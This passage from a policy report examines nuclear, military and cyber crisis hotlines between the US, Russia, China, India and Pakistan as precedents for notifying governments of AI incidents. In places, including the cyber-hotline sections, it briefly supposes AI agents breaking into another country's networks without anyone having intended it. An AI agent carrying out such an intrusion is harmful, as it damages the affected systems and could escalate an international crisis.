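- Staff: each side staffs its centre as it sees fit, provided that the centre works normally.
- Content: the two sides agree on the scope and format of each type of notice in advance.
- Voluntary messages: either side may also send anything else it likes, as a gesture of goodwill.
- Confidentiality: all messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise.
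- Review: representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year.

The agreed formats matter because, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out, they in effect preauthorise a notice, so an official can send it without going to a superior each time. A government that had to draft its first AI notice from scratch and put it through legal review during the incident would lose the hours when the notice would be most useful.

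The American centre operates day and night from a secured room on the State Department's seventh floor, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* says that watch officers handle messages in six languages. They use translation software and manuals that support staff constantly update, according to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*. Every two hours, somebody tests the line to Moscow through human contact. Staff would therefore probably discover a fault within hours, and a new officer would already have used the equipment before an emergency.

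Traffic grew as the two governments gave the centres more to do. In 1988 the centres exchanged 1,800 messages under two agreements. In 1997 the American centre handled 15,000 notices under about 20 agreements, many of them with other countries. Governments also use the centres for some cyber messages.

The American centre deals almost entirely with routine notices about inspections, weapons data and military exercises. Gottemoeller and Zhukov publish its figures for 2017 to 2022, and those for 2022 add up to roughly 5,000 messages. About two-fifths concerned New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Only twelve fell under "service and miscellaneous", presumably where an improvised message would appear.

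Much of that routine has since ended. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notices under it. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping to bring Russia back, and then stopped. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

The centres' main remaining job is to exchange missile launch notices between the United States and Russia under a 1988 agreement. In 2023 both countries confirmed that they were still testing the link. In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that it still exchanged launch notices with the United States, according to the state outlet RT, which did not name the channel. So the centres probably still work but carry far fewer messages.

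Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

China has no centre linked to the American one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov would like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, to join a common network, but they expect China to need convincing. In their view, Chinese officials are not used to communicating routinely without constant supervision from above, which would be a serious problem for a channel that has to work at any hour. But China has exchanged military data with Russia and three Central Asian states under agreements from 1996 and 1997, and it has a separate agreement with Russia on launch notices. So it does accept regular notices from a neighbour, at least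 when it trusts the arrangement.

### Did any of it reduce the risk of war?

Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, advocates for the centres, but she and Zhukov admit that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental nuclear war. They rely on two cases.

The first is from 11 September 2001. After the terrorist attacks on New York and Washington, the United States put its forces on high alert, which Russia might have taken as preparation for war. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, so the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, sent a message through the risk reduction centre, giving the new alert level and adding, "This is not directed at Russia". This is the clearest known example of a channel working as its designers hoped, but the message's effect is harder to show. Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President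 Bush that day, and he offered help, so he may never have suspected an attack.

In the second case, nobody used the centres. Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket in 1995 after notifying the Russian foreign ministry by the usual procedure, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, and President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike.

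Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it is fair to assume that a notice to the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This is plausible because the centre is inside the defence ministry. But the Norwegians did send a warning, and Russian officials lost it between two ministries. The case is better evidence about where a line should end than about whether to have one. It is an uncomfortable precedent for the US–China channel because that channel's leaders run trade and finance.

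There is little evidence beyond these cases. Nobody can compare the Cold War with one that had no hotline. The Cuban crisis ended peacefully before the line existed, and later crises also ended without nuclear war. Comparing the crises in which leaders used the line with those in which they did not would not help much either, because leaders tend to use it when things are already going badly. The hotline would therefore look dangerous even if it helped.

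People also disagree about what would count as success. Taylor and Bean (2022), in *Close Calls*, find several competing ideas of "communication" in institutional accounts of nuclear hotlines. If success means delivering messages quickly, the evidence is good, since the exchange of 5 June 1967 took about an hour, while the letters of 1962 took many hours. If it means calming the other side, the results were mixed, since the line sometimes did the reverse. Nobody knows whether the line helped prevent nuclear war.

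Miller calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having, and its cost is tiny next to the damage from a nuclear war. But a hotline message can also make a crisis more dangerous. Kosygin's message of 10 June 1967, for example, helped to bring an American fleet closer to Syria.

The best reply to that worry is that threats will get through without a hotline. Kosygin could have sent his threat through an ambassador, as Brezhnev apparently did six years later, and Johnson would probably still have moved his ships. Reassurance depends more on having a line ready, because it has to arrive before the other side acts on its fears. In 2001 the usual military link failed when it was needed, and Armitage had another only because officials had used it for routine notices for thirteen years.

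## Why have governments failed to call, or to answer?

Armitage's message reached Moscow in September 2001 because Russian officers were on duty to read it. Five months earlier, the American ambassador in Beijing had telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer. The United States and China have a long record of unanswered calls. A crisis channel can also fail because a government knows that something dangerous has happened and never calls. The clearest examples come from the Soviet Union, after the Chernobyl disaster, and from India.

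### The lines of 1998 and the collision of 2001

The United States and China signed two agreements in 1998 that are easy to confuse. In January the defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the basis of the regular talks on safety at sea. United Daily News describes it as the two militaries' first confidence-building measure. In April the foreign ministers signed an agreement for a direct telephone line between the presidents. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin first used the line in May, after India tested nuclear weapons.

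A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton said it was a mistake and tried to telephone Jiang. Jiang did not take a call until 14 May, a week after the bombing and four days after Clinton apologised in public. China was demanding an official apology, a full investigation and punishment for those responsible, and Jiang's refusal to talk added to the pressure.

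On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The EP-3, with 24 people on board, made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission. About twelve hours passed before a Chinese official met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, even though he was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. American diplomats first saw the crew on 3 April. China released them on 11 April, Washington time, after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the landing.

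Beijing demanded an apology and said the American aircraft had turned into the fighter. Washington said the fighter had flown dangerously close. Beijing's statement did not explain the twelve hours of silence. The United States then restricted contact as well, when Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld put exchanges with the Chinese military under case-by-case review that spring.

### A telephone link that works by appointment

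In February 2008, the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link, which they first used that April. Rules for using it in a crisis came seven years later, in the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). They show that officials use the link to arrange a conversation and should not expect a Chinese general to answer immediately.

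A side that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the caller's name and title, the person it wants to reach, the reason for the call, and a preferred and an alternative time. It normally gives 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it may ask for a call without notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, "positively or negatively", and the call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal. If the ministers cannot agree on a time, either side may propose someone more junior. If the secure link is down, the two sides should consider using an ordinary one.

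The mechanism is entirely voluntary, so a government can comply by promptly refusing in writing. It is also slow compared with older technology. In 1967, Johnson answered Kosygin's first teleprinter message in 70 minutes. Under the rules, officials are supposed to review every proposed call once a year, including those that never happened, and discuss the circumstances. The 1971 nuclear accidents agreement had no such review.

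Calls have sometimes gone through when they mattered. In late October 2020, shortly before the American election, rumours spread in China that the Trump administration might attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. The South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* calls the rumours unfounded and cites the Singapore-based analyst Collin Koh on "murmurs" among Chinese policymakers that Americans were becoming harder to communicate with. On 28 and 29 October, the Chinese and American militaries met by video for the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication.

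On 30 October, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that the United States was not about to attack China. Milley later told Congress that intelligence had shown the Chinese really were worried about an attack. No attack came, so nobody can say how much the call contributed, but Li answered it, and Milley could truthfully reassure him without either man having to admit fault.

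### The contacts China cut in 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and had told her not to come. On 5 August it announced eight countermeasures. Three were military and cancelled the annual defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and calls between regional commanders. Huanqiu, the Chinese-language edition of *Global Times*, repeats the official reason, that Pelosi had gone ahead despite strong Chinese objections.

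UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing "suspended the hotline" that August. This overstates the announcement, which did not mention the presidents' line or the defence telephone link. The difference may have been small in practice, since the U.S. Air Force's *Pentagon officials host Chinese counterparts for high level talks* reports the American complaint that Beijing "consistently denied or ignored" requests for contact at several levels.

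A recovery began on 22 November 2022, when the defence ministers, Wei Fenghe and Lloyd Austin, met in Cambodia. They agreed to maintain communication and strengthen crisis management, according to Caixin's *China and U.S. Defense Chiefs Agree to Keep Lines of Communication Open* (2022), but the agreement lasted about ten weeks.

On 28 January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. The United States said it was spying. On 3 February the Chinese foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. An American fighter shot it down the next day, and the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The Pentagon announced on 7 February that China had declined. Two days later the Chinese defence ministry said it had declined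 because the shootdown was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for the two militaries to talk.

China's refusal to answer gets most of the attention, but China also never called to warn about the balloon. If the Chinese account was true, someone in China could have reported a stray airship six days earlier, and the warning would have done China little harm. If the balloon was spying, as Washington believed, a warning would have given the operation away. China's silence during those six days fits the American account somewhat better, although the organisation that flew the balloon may not have told the foreign ministry.

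The United States also withheld contact to show displeasure. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing on 3 February because of the balloon. He met China's top diplomat in Munich two weeks later, so diplomatic contact continued even though military channels stayed closed.

Military contacts between the US and China took a long time to reopen. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023. Policy talks took place on 8 and 9 January 2024 (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). China's defence ministry said then that it wanted military relations based on "equality and respect" (Jiang, 2024, *China, US restart key defense policy dialogues*). In April, the two militaries held their first maritime safety meeting since December 2021 (Clark, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). A call between regional commanders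 followed in September, 25 months after Beijing had cancelled such calls.

The cuts of 2022 explain only part of the gap. The last policy talks before then took place in September 2021, according to *DOD Delegation Concludes Military Talks With China* (Clark, 2024), so the talks had already been idle for almost a year when Pelosi landed in Taipei.

In November 2024 the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, declined to meet US defence secretary Lloyd Austin at a conference in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that this was the first such breakdown in a year. Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

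### What Moscow knew about Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Officials in Moscow heard of an accident before dawn, and the government commission they set up reached the area that evening. On Sunday afternoon the authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat, but still told no foreign government.

On Monday morning, radiation set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. The Swedes first suspected their own reactor and sent most of the staff home. When measurements elsewhere and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, and Soviet officials said they knew of no accident. At about 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a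 reactor at Chernobyl and that a commission was at work. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

Moscow could have sent a warning through its embassies, the hotline to Washington or its seat at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body in Vienna. The IAEA's 1985 guidelines on telling neighbouring countries about radioactive releases were voluntary, and the 1971 agreement with the United States covered nuclear weapons but not power stations.

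The delay mattered because iodine tablets protect the thyroid gland best when people take them before or soon after exposure. Poland began handing out iodine on 29 April, based largely on its own measurements. A message on Saturday would have given it about three more days.

### The duty to notify after Chernobyl

Governments responded unusually quickly to the Chernobyl accident. They negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident over a few weeks in the summer of 1986, adopted it on 26 September and brought it into force on 27 October. The Soviet Union signed it on the first day it was open for signature.

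A state's duty to notify depends on three conditions. An accident must involve a civilian or military facility, or an activity, that belongs to the state or to people or companies under its control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiation safety in another state. The state must then "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It sends further details as they become available, including the assumed cause, and answers questions as far as is reasonably practicable. Every party must name a point of contact that is available at all hours.

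Some of these rules would suit AI well. A government has to report an accident at a private company's plant as well as at its own, and a similar clause for AI would have covered OpenAI in July 2026. The duty to report applies even when a release is only likely, so the government should not wait until the harm has reached its neighbour.

But the convention has serious gaps. The government at the source decides whether a release could matter to another country, and the text sets no radiation threshold. It requires notice "forthwith" but gives no deadline in hours, and it provides no inspections to check a notice and no penalty for a late one. The duty to notify doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily, and the five main nuclear powers said they would. A state that detects radiation of unknown origin has no duty to tell anyone, so the convention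 has no equivalent of Article 3 of the 1971 accidents agreement.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none reported an accident. European researchers later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Even if an accident had happened there, it could have argued that it had no duty to report it, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone's health.

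### The missile that fell near Mian Channu

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. Pakistan's air force detected it at 6.43 p.m. Seven minutes later the missile came down near Mian Channu, a town well inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

The unit that fired the missile must have known about the launch immediately, but India has not said publicly when its ministers found out. Pakistan's military described the incident at a press conference on the evening of 10 March. India's defence ministry admitted the launch the next day, about two days after it happened. The ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry, but did not explain the delay.

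Senior army operations officers in India and Pakistan spoke regularly on a dedicated telephone line, but Bloomberg reported that India did not use it to warn Pakistan about the missile it had launched. The same report, citing unnamed people, said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but held back because something about the launch looked wrong.

The two countries also had formal agreements, but neither required a call about this accident. Since 2005 they had promised each other advance notice of ballistic missile tests, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile that nobody meant to launch. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile was not carrying one.

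Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India did not accept. In August 2022 the Indian air force dismissed three officers after finding that they had departed from standard procedures. India's explanation of a "technical malfunction" had therefore been incomplete at best, and India would probably have had to correct an early notice that gave a cause. A notice that a missile was in flight and that nobody had ordered the launch would have been true from the first minute.

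### Testing the explanations

Four explanations come up repeatedly: a government goes silent to show displeasure, its officials lack the authority to speak, it fears blame, or it doesn't yet have the facts. All four can apply at once, but the silence should end at a different point under each, so it is possible to test them a little.

| Case | Displeasure | No authority to speak | Fear of blame | Lack of facts |
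|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP-3 collision, first twelve hours | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Contacts cut in August 2022 | Strong: Beijing said so | Weak | Weak | None |
| Refused call, February 2023 | Strong: Beijing said so | Weak | Possible | Weak |
| Chernobyl | None | Likely | Strong | Partial: the first day |
| Indian missile | None | Likely | Strong | Weak |

Displeasure best explains Beijing's refusals in 2022 and 2023. Beijing announced that it was cutting contacts and gave its reasons, as a government would if it wanted the other side to notice its displeasure. The contacts resumed after a summit between the presidents, which also fits this explanation. Some American analysts think Beijing also prefers that the crews of American ships and aircraft near China feel some risk, and so sees little benefit in a line that would make their patrols safer. This motive fits with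 Chinese objections to talk of "guardrails", but it is hard to distinguish from displeasure because either could lead to silence after a quarrel over Taiwan.

Neither motive can explain the silence after Chernobyl or the Indian missile launch. Moscow had no grievance against Sweden at the time, and India had nothing to gain by leaving Pakistan uncertain about what had happened.

In those two cases, the governments stayed silent until somebody else made the event public. Moscow spoke on the day Swedish diplomats started asking, and India spoke the day after Pakistan's press conference. This timing suggests fear of blame, since keeping quiet is of little use once the event is known. It also suggests that a lack of facts was not the main reason. Both governments eventually put out short statements written before any investigation had finished, and they could have sent something similar on the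 first day.

A lack of facts mattered early on at Chernobyl. The plant's managers told Moscow that the reactor was intact and reported radiation levels far below the true ones. By Sunday afternoon, however, the authorities knew enough to evacuate a town. A lack of facts may explain more in the EP-3 case. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, the best Chinese witness was another fighter pilot with his own conduct to defend, and Beijing depended on the local military for its information.

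Lack of authority is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because officials who lack permission to speak seldom say so. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that American calls on lines to China had rung for hours in an empty room. We would expect this if nobody near the telephone could answer without instructions from the top. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's view that Chinese officials need constant supervision is also consistent with this explanation. Lack of authority would also explain why Prueher's acquaintances in the Chinese military were of no use to him. It explains the balloon incident less well, because somebody in Beijing had enough authority to refuse within three days.

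More than one of these reasons could apply in the same AI incident. In the imagined break-in at a Chinese power company, Washington might keep quiet because it feared blame or lacked facts, while Beijing might refuse to talk out of anger. A written duty to notify would do little about Beijing's refusal, but it would help with Washington's silence, at least if its trigger fitted the event better than the India–Pakistan agreements fitted the BrahMos launch.

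### The military talks of 2026

American and Chinese military contacts have expanded again since late 2025. After meeting China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that they had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels" to calm disputes, according to The Watch. The two ministries had already had a telephone link for seventeen years. The Pentagon's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* records that American officials told their Chinese counterparts they wanted a wider range of military communications.

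The working group on crisis communication that first met before the 2020 election gathered in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Published accounts disagree about how often it had met. UA.News calls the November meeting the group's first. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* reports that a spokesman for China's defence ministry called it the fourth. The Pentagon's statement calls the group "annual", judging by Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

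UA.News calls the meeting the first, but it cannot have been, because a Pentagon release reproduced by Defense-Aerospace says that the two sides "convened the first Crisis Communications Working Group" on 28 and 29 October 2020. UA.News probably dropped a qualifier, since it says further down that the meeting was the first of its kind since the September announcement of a planned memorandum. The Chinese count of four is the only official number, and nothing contradicts it.

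The word "annual" is harder to reconcile with four meetings in six years. In May 2024 the Pentagon was still welcoming plans to convene such a group by the end of the year. Defense One (2024) reported that in December an American official listed discussions with the group among the past year's talks. Meetings in 2020, 2024, 2025 and 2026 would fit both "annual" and the count of four, but the 2025 meeting is a guess.

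Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side in November, opposite Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed more channels and faster ways to communicate. Officials at that level can draft procedures but cannot commit either country's forces to wait during a crisis. The Russian news agency Interfax reported that, according to one of the *South China Morning Post*'s sources, there was still no "institutionalised" system for managing crises at the top. The maritime safety talks continued separately, in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November.

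The larger project is a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention. After Xi's state visit in September, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign it "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a mid-November article in the South China Morning Post, reports that China proposed the memorandum and is keen on it. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about how much the document should cover. The delay was now on the American side, whereas for most of the previous four years Washington had asked for contact and Beijing had held back.

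The militaries had not reported signing the memorandum by 3 December, when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described them as still working to finalise it. That article describes the memorandum as covering accident prevention, which is narrower than the crisis communication in Xinhua's version. None of the published descriptions mentions AI, so it is unclear whether the memorandum would apply if an AI system caused a military incident.

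The busy diplomatic calendar of 2026 is only modest evidence that the lines would work in a crisis. If Beijing withholds contact to show displeasure, it will allow plenty of contact in a year when the two presidents were due to meet four times. The memorandum's real test would come after another visit to Taiwan or another shootdown, and the promise that Wei and Austin made in Cambodia did not hold after the balloon was shot down.

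## What have the cyber hotlines shown?

The military hotlines deal mostly with ships, aircraft and troops, whose nationality is usually clear. Since 2013 governments have also tried hotlines for cyber incidents, where the victim often doesn't know who is responsible. These are the nearest precedent for an AI channel. Governments seem to have used them very little, and the best-documented exchange was about a deliberate operation.

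### How cyber incidents resemble AI incidents

Investigators often need months to work out who is behind a cyber incident. Victoria Nuland, who ran European affairs at the State Department, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that she knew by December 2015 that somebody had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network, but not who (*Policy Response to the Russian Interference in the 2016 U.S. Elections*, 2018). The US government publicly blamed Russia in October 2016. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) argues that cyber actions are prone to escalate because intentions are hard to tell apart and consequences are hard to predict. AI agents add another uncertainty, because finding the company that runs an agent doesn't show whether anyone there wanted the attack.

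The networks involved are often private, so a government may know less than the companies do. In 2024 American agencies published a warning about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. Owners of power, water and similar systems then contacted the agencies to confirm that they had found the group in their networks and to ask for help, according to The Record. Each company may also see only part of an operation. Nuland said that before the 2016 election each technology company saw some of the Russian activity on its own platform, but the companies did not share what they saw with each other.

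Damage can also spread before officials have time to meet. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. Washington publicly blamed Russia the following February. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, describes a similarly fast attack on Microsoft's email servers. When the Chinese attackers learned that Microsoft was about to release a fix, they scanned almost the entire internet for servers they could still break into. The US–China defence link normally requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be far too long for incidents like these.

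### The three links of 2013

Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on a set of cyber links in June 2013. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013) covers political and military threats as well as crime and terrorism. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* explains who would use each link and why.

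| Link | Who is at each end | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Between computer emergency response teams, the specialists who help organisations deal with attacks | The American team in the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | A continuing exchange of technical details about malicious software that seems to come from the other country |
| Through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Staff on duty day and night at the State Department and the Russian Ministry of Defence | Formal questions about cyber incidents of national concern |
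| A secure voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis that a cyber incident has caused |

The arrangement was cheap because the nuclear centres already had trained staff and a tested connection, and the voice line became part of the existing hotline system. It also let the two governments match the seniority of the contact to the seriousness of the problem. Engineers could exchange details of a suspicious program without involving the Kremlin.

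The second link was explicitly for asking questions, which the victim would have needed to do in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. A government could use it to ask about an intrusion without first deciding whether the other government was responsible.

The two countries also created a working group to discuss cyber threats in calmer periods. It first met on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Washington suspended the commission that the group belonged to. The crisis links remained, but the officials who might have to use them no longer met regularly.

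### What Washington sent in 2016

Before the United States used the cyber hotline, it had warned Russia several times about interfering in the 2016 presidential election. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report on the government's response describes the main warnings. On 4 August the CIA director, John Brennan, raised the matter with the head of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). Obama confronted Putin on 5 September at a summit in China. On 7 October the national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin that threatened severe economic consequences. The Russians denied interfering each time. In his written reply to the October message, Putin also mentioned that Russia was a nuclear power.

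NBC News reported that the hotline message followed on 31 October, eight days before the vote. It went through the nuclear centres, which by then exchanged emails and attachments. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius, quoted by VOA, wrote that the Americans used a template designed for crisis communication.

The message covered two kinds of activity, and the Americans were much more confident about who was behind one than the other. In their public statement of 7 October, they had said they were confident that the Russian government had directed the theft of emails from American political organisations. They had also said that somebody was scanning state election systems, mostly from servers operated by a Russian company, but that they could not yet attribute this to the Russian government. Washington could therefore only use the message to accuse Russia of the email theft, but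 it still had a real question to ask about the scanning, and the link existed for such questions.

NBC's source also quoted the message as saying that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace, and that the United States would hold Russia to it. An official in Moscow could hardly have read this as a neutral inquiry.

The two governments exchanged eight messages, four from each side, but the committee found substantive information in only three. The Americans sent two of these, the original message and one with further technical details of the malicious activity. In the third, Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and had been a victim of some of it too. The other five were presumably acknowledgements and similar formalities.

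The equipment and procedures therefore worked, and Moscow answered, whereas many of Washington's calls to Beijing have gone unanswered. But the answer was of little use, because Russia would have denied involvement whether or not it was responsible. Washington also could not disprove Russia's claim to be a victim, since attackers often route their operations through other people's machines.

The Russian end of the line was in the Ministry of Defence, which made things worse. The ministry is the best place to send a notice about a missile launch, but Washington was complaining about election hacking, and the ministry includes the GRU, the military intelligence service whose officers American prosecutors later charged with that hacking.

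### Did the warnings change anything?

Rice told the committee that Russia had often objected when Washington failed to use the standard official channels, and that using the hotline dealt with this objection. She didn't see the message as an escalation. In the American view, Obama had already delivered the warning in person in September. By this account, the message had a modest purpose, which it would have served whatever Moscow replied.

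The participants disagree about the effect of the warnings as a whole. Avril Haines, the deputity national security adviser at the time, thought Obama's warning had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote itself. Michael Daniel, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, told the 2018 hearing that Russia had shifted from attacking election systems towards running influence campaigns on social media. Nuland did not know whether the warnings had slowed the Russians down. She said the Russians were a little less active in September than in October, and that the Kremlin pays more attention to what Americans do than to what they say.

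American officials detected no significant malicious cyber activity on election day, but later evidence makes it hard to argue that American warnings had deterred Russia. In October, GRU officers were still looking for weaknesses in county websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Days before the election, they sent more than a hundred emails containing malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. The Senate committee concluded that Russia had carried out significant additional cyber activity after Obama's September warning.

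This evidence cannot isolate the hotline's effect, because the hotline message came eight weeks after Obama spoke to Putin and more than three weeks after the public accusation. If Russia did hold back from something worse, the earlier warnings are at least as likely to be the reason.

### The US–China line for cyber crime

The United States and China set up their own cyber hotline for a much narrower purpose, which grew out of a dispute over commercial espionage. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, and Beijing cancelled a military dialogue on cyber issues in protest. By the summer of 2015 Washington was reportedly preparing sanctions that would have overshadowed Xi's first state visit. Segal recounts that Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the party's highest officials, to negotiate a resolution.

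In September 2015 the two presidents promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, as CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* points out. Each government also promised to respond promptly to the other's requests for help with malicious activity coming from its own territory, and ministers would meet to review how well this was working.

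The hotline was part of that review system. The text, reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), provides for it so that officials can escalate a dispute about such a request. For example, if American investigators asked China about a server that criminals were using and got no useful reply, a more senior American official could use the hotline to complain. This made it closer to a complaints procedure than to the Washington-Moscow line that the blog's title alludes to.

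US and Chinese ministers held their first meeting on cybercrime on 1 December 2015, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). According to a document published by the National Security Archive, the two sides agreed on the hotline's scope and procedures in June 2016 and decided to test it before September. They also planned a second tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented incident.

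It is unclear whether anyone then used the hotline for a real incident. The Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) says that both sides welcomed its launch and decided to "continue to use" it. Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump* (2016) took this to mean that the two countries were already using it. But "use" may refer only to the planned test. The official summaries don't name any incident raised through the hotline or give the number of calls. The two governments promised to review its use routinely, so they may know of cases they have never made public.

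In October 2017, under Trump, the United States and China said they would "maintain and make full use" of the hotline for urgent problems connected with significant cyber incidents (Department of Justice, *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue*, 2017). This was a broader role than the 2015 text gave it. They hoped to meet again in 2018. But by that July, the US trade office had accused China of breaking its promise on commercial espionage, and the State Department would say only that it might seek further dialogue (Mitchell, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*, 2018). Nothing public since then shows the hotline in use.

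The promise itself did not last much longer. One security company saw monthly break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked fall from sixty in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, but much of the drop came before the agreement. By 2018 Chinese commercial hacking had clearly returned. Segal thinks Beijing may have used the pause to move the hacking from the military to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security, who were harder to catch.

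If he is right, the US–China line had the same weakness as the Russian one. The 2015 agreement assigned the Ministry of State Security, among other Chinese bodies, to the ministerial dialogue, so Americans complaining about the ministry's hackers would have been complaining to the ministry itself.

### Lists of people to call

Most pairs of governments have no cyber hotline, so international organisations have compiled lists of contacts. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. It adopted its first cyber confidence-building measures in 2013. Under one of them, each state voluntarily names a contact for cyber incidents, updates the details every year and reports any change within thirty days. Almost all members have named a contact.

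The United Nations opened a similar global directory in May 2024. Governments can list a diplomat, a technical specialist or both. More than a hundred of the UN's 193 members had done so by 2025.

Both organisations send test messages to find out whether the contacts reply, and the UN plans to do this every six months. These checks are useful because officials change jobs and telephone numbers go out of date. But a reply to a routine test only shows that somebody reads the messages, not that this person could get an answer from an intelligence service in the middle of the night. The published figures mostly cover membership, which is even weaker evidence of readiness.

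The working group that created the UN directory ended in July 2025, when governments agreed to replace it with a permanent forum that would start work in 2026 and maintain the directory. The OSCE list faces a harder political environment. Russia and Ukraine both stayed in the organisation after the 2022 invasion, but a shared list of telephone numbers can do little for two countries at war.

In UN discussions in 2021, a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, also agreed that a government should acknowledge a notice about malicious activity coming from its territory, and that doing so does not mean it accepts the notice's claims. An official can therefore reply within minutes without admitting anything. According to Segal, the group's 2015 report says that evidence of where an attack came from may not be enough to show that a state was behind it. China and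 Russia had pressed this point because they disliked American accusations, but it would protect the United States equally well if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network.

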